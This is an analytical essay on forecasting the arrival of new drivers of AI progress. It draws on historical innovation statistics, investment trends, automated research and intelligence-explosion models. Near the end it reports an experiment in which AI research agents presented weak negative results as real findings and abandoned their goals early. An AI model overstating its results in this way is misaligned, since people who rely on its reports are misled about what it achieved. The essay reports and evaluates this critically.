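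The nanoGPT speedrun, for example, has 77 records. If they arrived as the theorem assumes, a change in the rate of about 1% per record would be detectable, or 2% if the starting rate is unknown. But without a log of contestants' hours, a falling rate could mean either that ideas were running out or that contestants were losing interest. Even with a perfect log, the records would cover only small improvements within one driver, and these may run out at a different speed from drivers themselves.

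## Do longer records of major inventions help?

The alternative to counting smaller advances is to count large ones outside AI. Since the 1970s, economists have compiled lists of basic innovations, which are new products or processes of fundamental importance, such as the railway, and dated each by its first commercial success. Three of these lists cover 1800 to 1968: Gerhard Mensch's has 133 entries, J. J. van Duijn's has 158, and one by Haustein and Neuwirth has 170. With more than a hundred events instead of five, researchers have a better chance of telling whether large advances come steadily, in bursts or at an increasing rate.

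### Do breakthroughs come when old technology stops paying?

In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter described waves of growth about 50 years long, each set off by radical innovations. Simon Kuznets replied in a review that Schumpeter had neither shown that such innovations come in bunches nor explained why they should.

Mensch's 1975 explanation was that firms still profiting from existing technology have little reason to gamble on something new, so radical innovations are delayed until a depression, when the old products are no longer profitable. This closely resembles the two-state hazard for AI, in which labs look seriously for a new paradigm only after the present one stalls. If Mensch was right, history gives some support for expecting a stalled AI industry to find a new paradigm quickly.

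Mensch's evidence was poor. According to Silverberg's *Long Waves* (2003), critics objected that he relied on a collection of cases that was never meant to be representative and covered inventions more than innovations. Kleinknecht, in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), accepted much of this criticism but argued that innovations came in broad waves that began during the bad years and continued into the recovery. He merged the three lists into a sample of 311 cases, counting each innovation once for every list that included it. He then divided the years after 1861 into periods of strong and weak innovation, each starting about 12 years before the matching turn in economic growth.

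He also tested each list separately. These are the results for Haustein and Neuwirth's:

| Period | Kleinknecht's prediction | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Weak | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | Strong | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Weak | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | Strong | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Weak | 1.27 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.02, but the last was not. Kleinknecht found no waves before the middle of the nineteenth century, only a steady increase. He accepted that so few waves could never prove a regular cycle.

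Silverberg doubts Kleinknecht's t-test because it assumes roughly bell-shaped data, while the yearly counts are mostly zero, one or two. The test also didn't account for the upward trend, and dividing a random series into periods can pick out stretches that are high or low by chance. In earlier work with Lehnert, Silverberg found essentially no correlation between innovation and concurrent productivity growth. If bad times triggered innovation, the correlation should have been negative. Innovation did predict productivity growth 20 to 30 years later.

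Even if Kleinknecht's waves are real, they give only limited support for expecting a new driver soon after AI progress stalls. The innovation rate roughly doubled from weak periods to strong ones, whereas the hazard in the two-state example rose twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 a year. The lists combine many industries that didn't all stall at once, so a large response in one industry could look small in the total. Still, nothing in the lists suggests a response close to twentyfold.

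The dating rule matters here too. Kleinknecht repeated his test on Baker's collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents for 363 important items, such as the zip fastener. Patent dates are closer to invention than to commercial success, and the waves in them were somewhat weaker. Mensch had also found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. A list of AI drivers dated by products, such as ChatGPT, may therefore look more bunched than one dated by papers.

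### Five cycles

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, looked for regular cycles. They used yearly counts from 1764 to 1976, ranging from zero to eight innovations a year, which Silverberg and Bart Verspagen had assembled from van Duijn's list and Haustein and Neuwirth's. Each innovation counts once, at its earliest date. The model is a Poisson process whose rate changes with time:

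rate in year t = exp(α₀ + α₁t + cycles)

The α₁ term is a steady exponential trend, and each cycle is a sine wave of fixed length. De Groot and Franses tried 66 cycle lengths one at a time and kept the five that fit best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

With all five cycles in one model, the p-values were 0.008 for the 5-year cycle, 0.11 for 13 years, 0.005 for 24 years, 0.34 for 34 years and 0.0001 for 61 years. The 13- and 34-year cycles aren't significant at the usual 0.05 level. The other three p-values overstate the evidence, because a search through 66 lengths will usually turn up a few good fits by luck. After a crude correction that multiplies each p-value by 66, only the 61-year cycle remains significant, at about 0.007. The record is long enough for only three and a half repeats of that cycle, so it could instead be a bend in the long-run trend.

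The cycles also don't line up consistently with the economy's long wave. Low points in the wave coincided with low points in innovation before 1850, but with peaks in innovation from 1883. De Groot and Franses acknowledged having too few cycles to say which pattern would continue. They also pointed out that their cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers, which shows how easily people can find patterns in a list of five numbers.

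The 61-year cycle is not a good reason to lower a forecast of the next AI driver, and few people would treat it as one. Its last low point in the data was 1971, so a literal reading puts the next in about 2032.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) defined clustering in several precise ways and tested each with Poisson regressions on their combined series. The data supported only the weakest version. The yearly counts varied more than expected from a Poisson process, but the bursts did not come at regular intervals, and a burst in one year didn't make another more likely in the next. Their conclusion that people who explained long economic waves by clusters of innovations went beyond the evidence seems right.

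### What does extra variation do to a forecast?

In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their average. Counts with a larger variance are overdispersed. Suppose five-year periods are equally likely to be slow, with 0.06 drivers a year, or busy, with 0.30. The average rate is 0.18 a year, as on the short list, so a five-year period still has 0.9 arrivals on average, but the variance rises from 0.9 to 1.26.

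| Arrivals in five years | Constant rate of 0.18 | Slow or busy period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 48% |
| One | 37% | 28% |
| Two | 16% | 14% |
| Three or more | 6% | 10% |

Both extremes become more likely. A forecaster who used the plain Poisson model would be too confident that about one driver would arrive, and would underestimate the chance of a long period without one.

The usual way to model this is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

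mean + mean²/k

A small k means a lot of extra variation, and a very large k gives the Poisson model. The course notes *Negative binomial regression* give two possible causes of the extra variation: the underlying rate may vary for reasons nobody has measured, or one event may make the next more likely. In the model with a difficulty step, the second cause would make δ negative. Silverberg and Verspagen's tests found no such effect, so a varying rate is the better explanation for basic innovations.

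Kleinknecht's published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the effect. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list from 1861 to 1972, the variance of the yearly counts is about 1.3 times the average. That would give a ten-year forecast of about 12 innovations a standard deviation of 4.0, instead of the Poisson value of 3.5. Within three of Kleinknecht's five periods, the variance is slightly below the average. The largest ratio is 1.6, for 1881 to 1901, but if all five periods were Poisson, there would be about a one in six chance of at least one ratio that high.

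That much variation in the rate lowers the chance of a new AI driver within five years only from 59% to 56%, even if slow and busy spells last the full five years. If the rate changes at random from year to year, the chance stays at 59%. Uncertainty about the average rate matters far more, because estimating that rate from three arrivals gives a five-year chance anywhere between 17% and 93%.

Drivers could cluster more than basic innovations do, because they are rarer and more radical. Silverberg and Verspagen's *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* treats technology as a space in which discoveries connect to one another. According to Silverberg, more radical innovations cluster more in that model. This is a model result, though, and AI has had too few drivers to check it.

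### Two centuries of a rising rate

The most useful result in this literature is the trend, which gets less attention than the cycles. De Groot and Franses estimate the trend coefficient α₁ at 0.0105, so the rate of basic innovations grew by about 1% a year and doubled every 66 years. Without the cycles, their model gives about 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 and 2.8 in 1976. Silverberg reports growth of between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the series. Silverberg and Verspagen found that a curved trend fitted better than a straight exponential, so the growth may not have been steady. The upward trend is still far clearer than any pattern in the AI lists.

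Applying the growth of 1% a year directly to AI raises the chance of a driver within five years only from 59% to about 60%. It is more interesting to compare the trend with the growth of research. If research had grown throughout the two centuries at 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson used for the United States after 1930, a 1% rise in research would have gone with a rise of about 0.25% in the innovation rate.

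The exponent of 0.25 already includes any loss from ideas getting harder to find. If the same relationship held in AI, with research effort growing by 11% a year, the chance of a new driver within five years would be 69%. But nobody measured research effort in the eighteenth century, and it probably grew more slowly than it did after 1930. If its growth averaged only 2% a year, the exponent would be about 0.5 and the chance nearly 80%.

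There is good reason to think both figures are too high. Between 1764 and 1976, research spread into many new fields, each with its own easy discoveries, so the total rate could have risen even if ideas were running out in every field. AI, by contrast, is one field, where extra researchers mostly join the same search.

Pooling many fields also hides any memory within them. Imagine 60 fields, each of which produces a basic innovation exactly every 50 years, with the starting dates scattered at random. Together they would produce 1.2 a year, close to the average on Haustein and Neuwirth's list. The combined record would look almost like a Poisson process, even though each field is perfectly regular. So the failure to find regular timing in basic innovations is weak evidence about whether an AI driver can be overdue.

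The lists share some of the problems of the AI record. Experts chose the entries, and van Duijn's list overlaps only modestly with Haustein and Neuwirth's, although both cover the same period. The dates also often differ, usually by a few years. For example, one list may date the steamship by its first commercial success and another by its first Atlantic crossing. Hindsight probably adds too many recent entries to the AI lists, but these lists may have too few. Kleinknecht warned that it can take years to recognise a major innovation, which might explain the apparent decline in the 1960s. Some of the 1% trend could be due to people forgetting some eighteenth-century inventions.

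### General-purpose technologies and open conjectures

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are used across much of the economy and lead to many further inventions. They resemble AI drivers more closely than most basic innovations do, but there have been very few of them. Schumpeter's three long upswings, which can stand in for the arrival of such technologies, began in 1787, 1843 and 1898, about 55 years apart. At that rate, the chance of a new one within any five years is about 9%. But three dates are no better a basis for an estimate than the AI record, and an upswing can start decades after the technology behind it first appears.

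There are many more mathematical conjectures than general-purpose technologies, and most have a clear beginning and end. Davidson's figure for them, a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, implies a median wait of about 118 years. But that figure is for solving one particular problem that someone has already stated, whereas finding any of the undiscovered drivers would count as the arrival of a new one.

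If each undiscovered driver were as hard to find as the proof of a typical conjecture, about 31 of them would have to be within reach to produce the short list's rate of 0.18 a year. With only five, the chance of finding one within five years would be about 14%, and with a hundred it would be 95%. Nobody knows how many drivers remain to be found, so the conjecture data can't be used to choose between these probabilities.

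## How would slower investment or automated research change the forecast?

Neither AI's own history nor the longer record of inventions shows whether the rate of new drivers is about to rise or fall. A forecaster can still test how much a change would affect the forecast by starting every calculation from the same rate and changing one assumption at a time. The calculations here start from 0.18 a year, the average on the short list.

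### Three forecasts from one starting rate

| What happens from now on | One driver within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Two drivers within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort grows 40% a year, ideas get no harder | 35% | 76% | 99% | 41% |
| The rate stays constant | 30% | 59% | 83% | 23% |
| Effort stops growing, difficulty follows cumulative effort | 24% | 41% | 55% | 10% |

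The top row assumes an effort elasticity η of 0.5, so the rate rises by about 18% a year, from 0.18 now to 0.42 after five years.

The bottom row makes the rate proportional to current effort divided by cumulative effort, as in Kortum's model. After a long period of 40% annual growth, all past research adds up to about three years of work at today's pace. If effort then stays flat for five years, the total grows to 2.7 times its size, so the rate falls from 0.18 to 0.07.

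Rising difficulty accounts for the gap between 76% and 59%. If effort kept growing by 40% a year and difficulty followed cumulative effort, the two would rise at the same pace and the rate would stay at 0.18. The gap between 59% and 41% comes from the halt in growth. The middle row therefore covers both a future in which effort keeps growing and ideas keep getting harder, and one in which neither happens.

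The bottom row is also the most sensitive to how strongly difficulty responds. If both current and cumulative effort had an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, its five-year forecast would be 49%. The 40% growth rate is a compromise between the 11% a year that Davidson used for the whole field and the threefold growth at the leading labs. At 11%, the five-year forecasts range only from 52% to 64%.

If difficulty rises only when a driver arrives, the model gives the same forecasts until the next arrival as a model with no difficulty. Both give 76% if effort keeps growing and 59% if it stops.

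The arrival-based model affects forecasts of a second driver. With effort growing 40% a year, the chance of two drivers within five years is 41% if ideas get no harder to find, but 21% if the first arrival cuts the rate by 61%, as a difficulty step of 0.95 implies.

Every forecast is less certain if two drivers are needed. At the constant rate, the median wait rises from under four years for one driver to more than nine for two. The gap between the three scenarios also widens. The highest chance of one driver arriving within five years is less than twice the lowest, but for two drivers it is four times the lowest. A sceptic's forecast therefore depends much more on assumptions about effort and difficulty if they think AGI needs two more discoveries rather than one.

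### The wait between discovery and effect

The table's probabilities are for a driver's arrival, but most forecasts are about what AI systems can do, and a new driver takes time to change that. If a driver needs two years to scale and the search is starting from nothing, it has to arrive within three years to have its effect within five, which lowers the chance at the constant rate from 59% to 42%. A three-year lag lowers it to 30%, and a five-year lag, as with the transformer, lowers it to zero.

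Those figures assume that nobody has found the next driver yet. With a two-year lag and a steady rate of 0.18, there is a 30% chance that someone found one in the past two years that hasn't taken effect yet. Accounting for that possibility brings the forecast back to 59%, because a fixed lag delays every driver equally, including those already found. The lag lowers the forecast only if the forecaster can rule out a driver that is already being scaled, which is hard to do from outside the labs.

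In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects a much shorter lag next time because the labs have already scaled up. Test-time reasoning partly supports this. It took three years to go from invention to take-over, compared with five for the transformer, but three years is still a long time in a five-year forecast. Researchers needed much of that time to learn how to train models to reason, and spare chips don't remove that step.

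Other delays would remain even if the method worked immediately. According to a working paper on automated research by Alan Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more, and small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Labs would also have to divert chips from paying customers or from the next version of a product that already sells. A lag of one to three years therefore seems more likely than a few months. At the constant rate, if no new driver is already on its way, the chance that one takes effect within five years is 51% with a one-year lag and 30% with a three-year lag.

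### How long can spending keep growing?

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Another five years at that pace would multiply it almost a hundredfold. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are already investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If AI investment were 1% of the economy today, a hundredfold increase would make it as large as today's entire economy. Investment therefore cannot keep growing at its historical rate, and a forecaster has to estimate when it will slow.

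Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic shows little sign of slowing yet. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, though they also think the current approach could reach its limits by then.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how a compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities. In the model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as labs run more experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder.

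In the long run, the rate of algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to the growth rate of computing for experiments. If computing for training and computing for experiments both grow at the same rate as total research computing, the growth rates of effective compute and the time horizon are also proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of computing then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

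Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, who built the model, tested one part of it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only training compute varies. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope for all models and benchmarks explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the models used compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, which would make future gains smaller than the model predicts.

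One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the existing trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The forecast assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, which is slower than the trend since 2024, so the dates matter less than the length of the delays. Including human researchers in the model hardly changes the result, because halving the growth of computing would then cut the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

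The long-run arrival rate of drivers, ηg/δ, behaves in the same way. If the logarithmic growth rate of effort, g, fell by half, the average gap between drivers would double, from 5.6 years to about eleven. A five-year forecast changes less, because the slowdown takes time to have an effect. The table assumes that difficulty follows cumulative effort and that effort has been growing 40% a year.

| Growth of effort | Driver within 5 years | Within 10 years |
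|---|---|---|
| Continues at 40% a year | 59% | 83% |
| Continues for two years, then stops | 52% | 65% |
| Stops now | 41% | 55% |

Research effort could keep growing even if spending froze. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so a fixed budget buys more experiments every year. If computing has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and staff numbers stay flat, effort would grow by about 31% a year. The chance of a new driver arriving within five years would then be 56%, compared with 59% under uninterrupted growth.

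But if only experiments near full scale can validate a driver, cheaper computing may not allow more of these experiments, because the largest models would grow too. The bottom row of the table would then apply.

Slower investment might bring the next driver sooner, because more of the research may go into alternatives once scaling the present driver becomes too expensive. If the share aimed at alternatives tripled while total effort stayed flat, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the rate from 0.18 to 0.31, and the five-year chance to 79%. The effect depends on why investment slows. A lab with plenty of money and disappointing models has a reason to look for alternatives, but a collapse in funding would close the neolabs that are already looking for them.

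### Counting AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of the work that people used to do, so research effort should include them, but nobody has a good way of counting them. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurement that, by mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, this would be equivalent to quadrupling OpenAI's research staff. Li and colleagues caution that running time isn't the same as effective research labour, and OpenAI notes in its report that computing power also rose over the same period and that people still steered the work.

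The share of work that agents complete is more informative. Anthropic reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development under only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If its researchers could put all the time they saved into the remaining 74%, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. If the whole field did the same and the extra effort helped to find drivers, then with η at 0.5 the arrival rate would rise from 0.18 to 0.21 and the five-year chance from 59% to 65%.

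Anthropic also reports that AI writes more than 80% of its approved code. By the same arithmetic, its researchers would be five times as productive. That overestimates the gain, because research also involves choosing problems, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

The effect of automated research could become far larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier company could have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies employ thousands, so their research labour would increase roughly a thousandfold.

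If computing for experiments didn't grow, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort only tenfold, assuming a weight of one-third on labour. With η at 0.5, the arrival rate would rise about threefold, to 0.57 a year, and the chance of a new driver within five years would be 94%. These figures may be too high, since the agents would need chips that could otherwise run experiments. If labour can't replace computing at all, extra researchers would just wait for results. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

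### Improvements that speed up the next one

So far, AI has raised research effort by a fixed amount. A better AI system might also be a better researcher, so each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Li and colleagues' model represents this feedback as a random process. When AI has capability A, the wait for the next improvement is memoryless, with a rate of

κ · A^ε

The constant κ sets the scale. Each improvement multiplies A by a factor greater than 1, which changes the rate for the next improvement. The exponent ε equals β(r − 1), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and r is the returns ratio, or how much software improves for each proportional increase in research effort.

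The result depends on whether r is above 1:

- If r is above 1, each improvement shortens the average wait for the next. The waits shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, so the model reaches infinite capability on a finite date.
- If r equals 1, the average wait never changes and capability grows exponentially.
- If r is below 1, the waits get longer and progress slows down.

Li and colleagues proved that randomness doesn't change this threshold, whatever the sizes of the improvements. It affects only the date. They don't expect infinite capability in reality, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

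They illustrate the timing with a returns ratio of about 1.39, which is in the range of estimates for AI software, and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the average waits are 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6 and so on, for a total of 19 months. Because the waits are random, the total has a 90% chance of falling between 10 and 32 months. If each improvement is tenfold, the average total is 25 months and the 90% range is 7 to 57 months. Improvements as large as those from new drivers would therefore make the date very hard to predict, even if a forecaster knew every parameter.

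That example assumes much faster initial progress than the record of drivers shows. With tenfold improvements, its initial rate is 0.8 a year, over four times the short list's 0.18. If the initial rate is 0.18 and the other numbers stay the same, the first driver takes 5.6 years on average, the second another 2.3 and the third less than one. The average waits for the infinite series of drivers add up to about 9.4 years. The chance of a first driver within five years is still 59%, because the feedback starts only when that driver arrives, but the chance of two in that time rises from 23% to 39%.

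This calculation leaves out the small improvements that come between drivers. If those improvements make AI better at research, and that helps it find new drivers, the arrival rate would also rise before the first new driver arrives.

### A certain explosion with an endless average wait

Uncertainty about the returns ratio adds more to the chance of a very long wait than the randomness of discoveries does. If improvements are small, the random waits between discoveries average out and the explosion date is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate of capability. Halving the exponent ε doubles the time to the explosion, and an ε close to zero makes it very long.

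The wait exceeds t only if ε is positive but smaller than 1/(gt). If a forecaster considers values of ε just above zero about equally plausible, the probability that ε falls in that range is proportional to the range's width, so it halves whenever t doubles. This is the same long tail as in Lindy's law, and it makes the average wait infinite even if the forecaster is certain that r is above 1.

Li and colleagues worked through an example with a range of plausible returns ratios (r) that matches one published estimate. The chance that r exceeds 1 is 74%. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. A forecaster could therefore believe that an explosion is very likely and will probably come soon, while still allowing for decades of waiting. Li and colleagues emphasise that these numbers illustrate the mathematics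 and are not predictions about AI development.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

These models assume that an improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a lab has to train a new model and put it to work first. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, D, between an improvement and its effect on research labour:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t − D))^λ

Here λ is the returns to labour, and c and k are constants. Difficulty depends on today's capability, but the AI researchers are the ones available D months ago. Their capability over the next D months is therefore already known and finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of each later period of D months. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, and Li and colleagues proved this for the random version too.

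Growth with a delay can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and the same returns ratio, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would become ten-thousandfold in about 6.4 months and hundred-millionfold in about 6.4 more. The theorem rules out a mathematical infinity, but we can infer little from it about safety or speed in the real world.

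The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. For AI to improve without limit before a given date, it has to go round the loop infinitely many times by then, so the generation times have to add up to a finite number.

Ord illustrates this with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, in which AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. This fails if the generation time shrinks too slowly. If generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, however large each improvement is. Unlimited growth by a fixed date is also impossible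 if the generation time can't fall below some minimum.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of AI improvement. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving its initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quickest of these loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower loops also advance. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate from the pace of human researchers to a much faster steady pace, then later level off.

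Drivers have had long generation times, about five years for the transformer and three for reasoning. In the calculation with tenfold improvements, immediate feedback raised the chance of two drivers within five years from 23% to 39%. If the first driver needs three years before it speeds up the search, the chance is only 26%, because little of the five-year period is left when the speedup begins.

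Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without an infinite explosion. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. If the same speed-up applied to the arrival of new drivers, the rate would rise to 1.8 a year, and the average wait would be less than seven months.

His argument also implies that measuring the returns ratio can't settle whether growth becomes infinite, because that depends on returns at every future level of capability, and a lab can measure them only at the levels it has reached. A ratio above 1 today is still some evidence for an explosion. The length of the generation time and how quickly it is falling would also be useful evidence.

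### Can AI discover a driver?

In these models, AI researchers are equivalent to faster or more numerous human researchers. But if AI can only carry out known kinds of work, it may improve the present driver quickly without bringing the next one much closer. It could even delay the search for the next driver by keeping the present one productive for longer.

The strongest evidence of AI doing research comes from tasks that a computer can score. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that outperformed human experts on a problem in AI safety research. Agents have also beaten human baselines at speeding up the training of small language models. Choosing ideas is harder to test, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that current benchmarks cover software engineering much better than generating and ranking research ideas. It cites an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would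 do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test the whole process. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and internet access. They couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

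The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use.

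Abandoning ambitious ideas early is a serious weakness in a search for new drivers of AI progress. New approaches often do badly at first, so a researcher has to tell which ideas need more work and which are wrong. Both agents scored higher for originality than for overall quality (3 and 2 out of 4). In this small sample, poor judgement and a lack of persistence seem to have held them back more than a lack of ideas.

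But two papers are too few to establish how often agents would succeed. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, and found nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. Newer models have since come out, and the researchers plan further tests.

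Some evidence also suggests that AI can write publishable papers. One system produced three manuscripts for a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to discount such results. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

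However, a driver doesn't have to begin as a good paper on an open question. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on machine translation, where a computer can score the output. Agents are already good at improving scores, so they might find a driver if it produced a measurable gain in a small experiment. They would be less likely to find one that did worse than existing methods until someone scaled it up, or one that required a new way of measuring progress.

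AI may also get better at open-ended research soon. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Those extrapolations come mostly from tasks with clear measures of success, so they are weaker evidence about the search for new drivers than about engineering. They also report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

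For now, a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI's share of research work increases the search for drivers by the same amount. If AI were equally likely to leave the arrival rate at 0.18 per year or double it, the chance of a new driver within five years would be 71%, the average of 59% and 83%. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the rate would take four times as much effective effort in the search itself, and the labs haven't yet published a measure of that effort.
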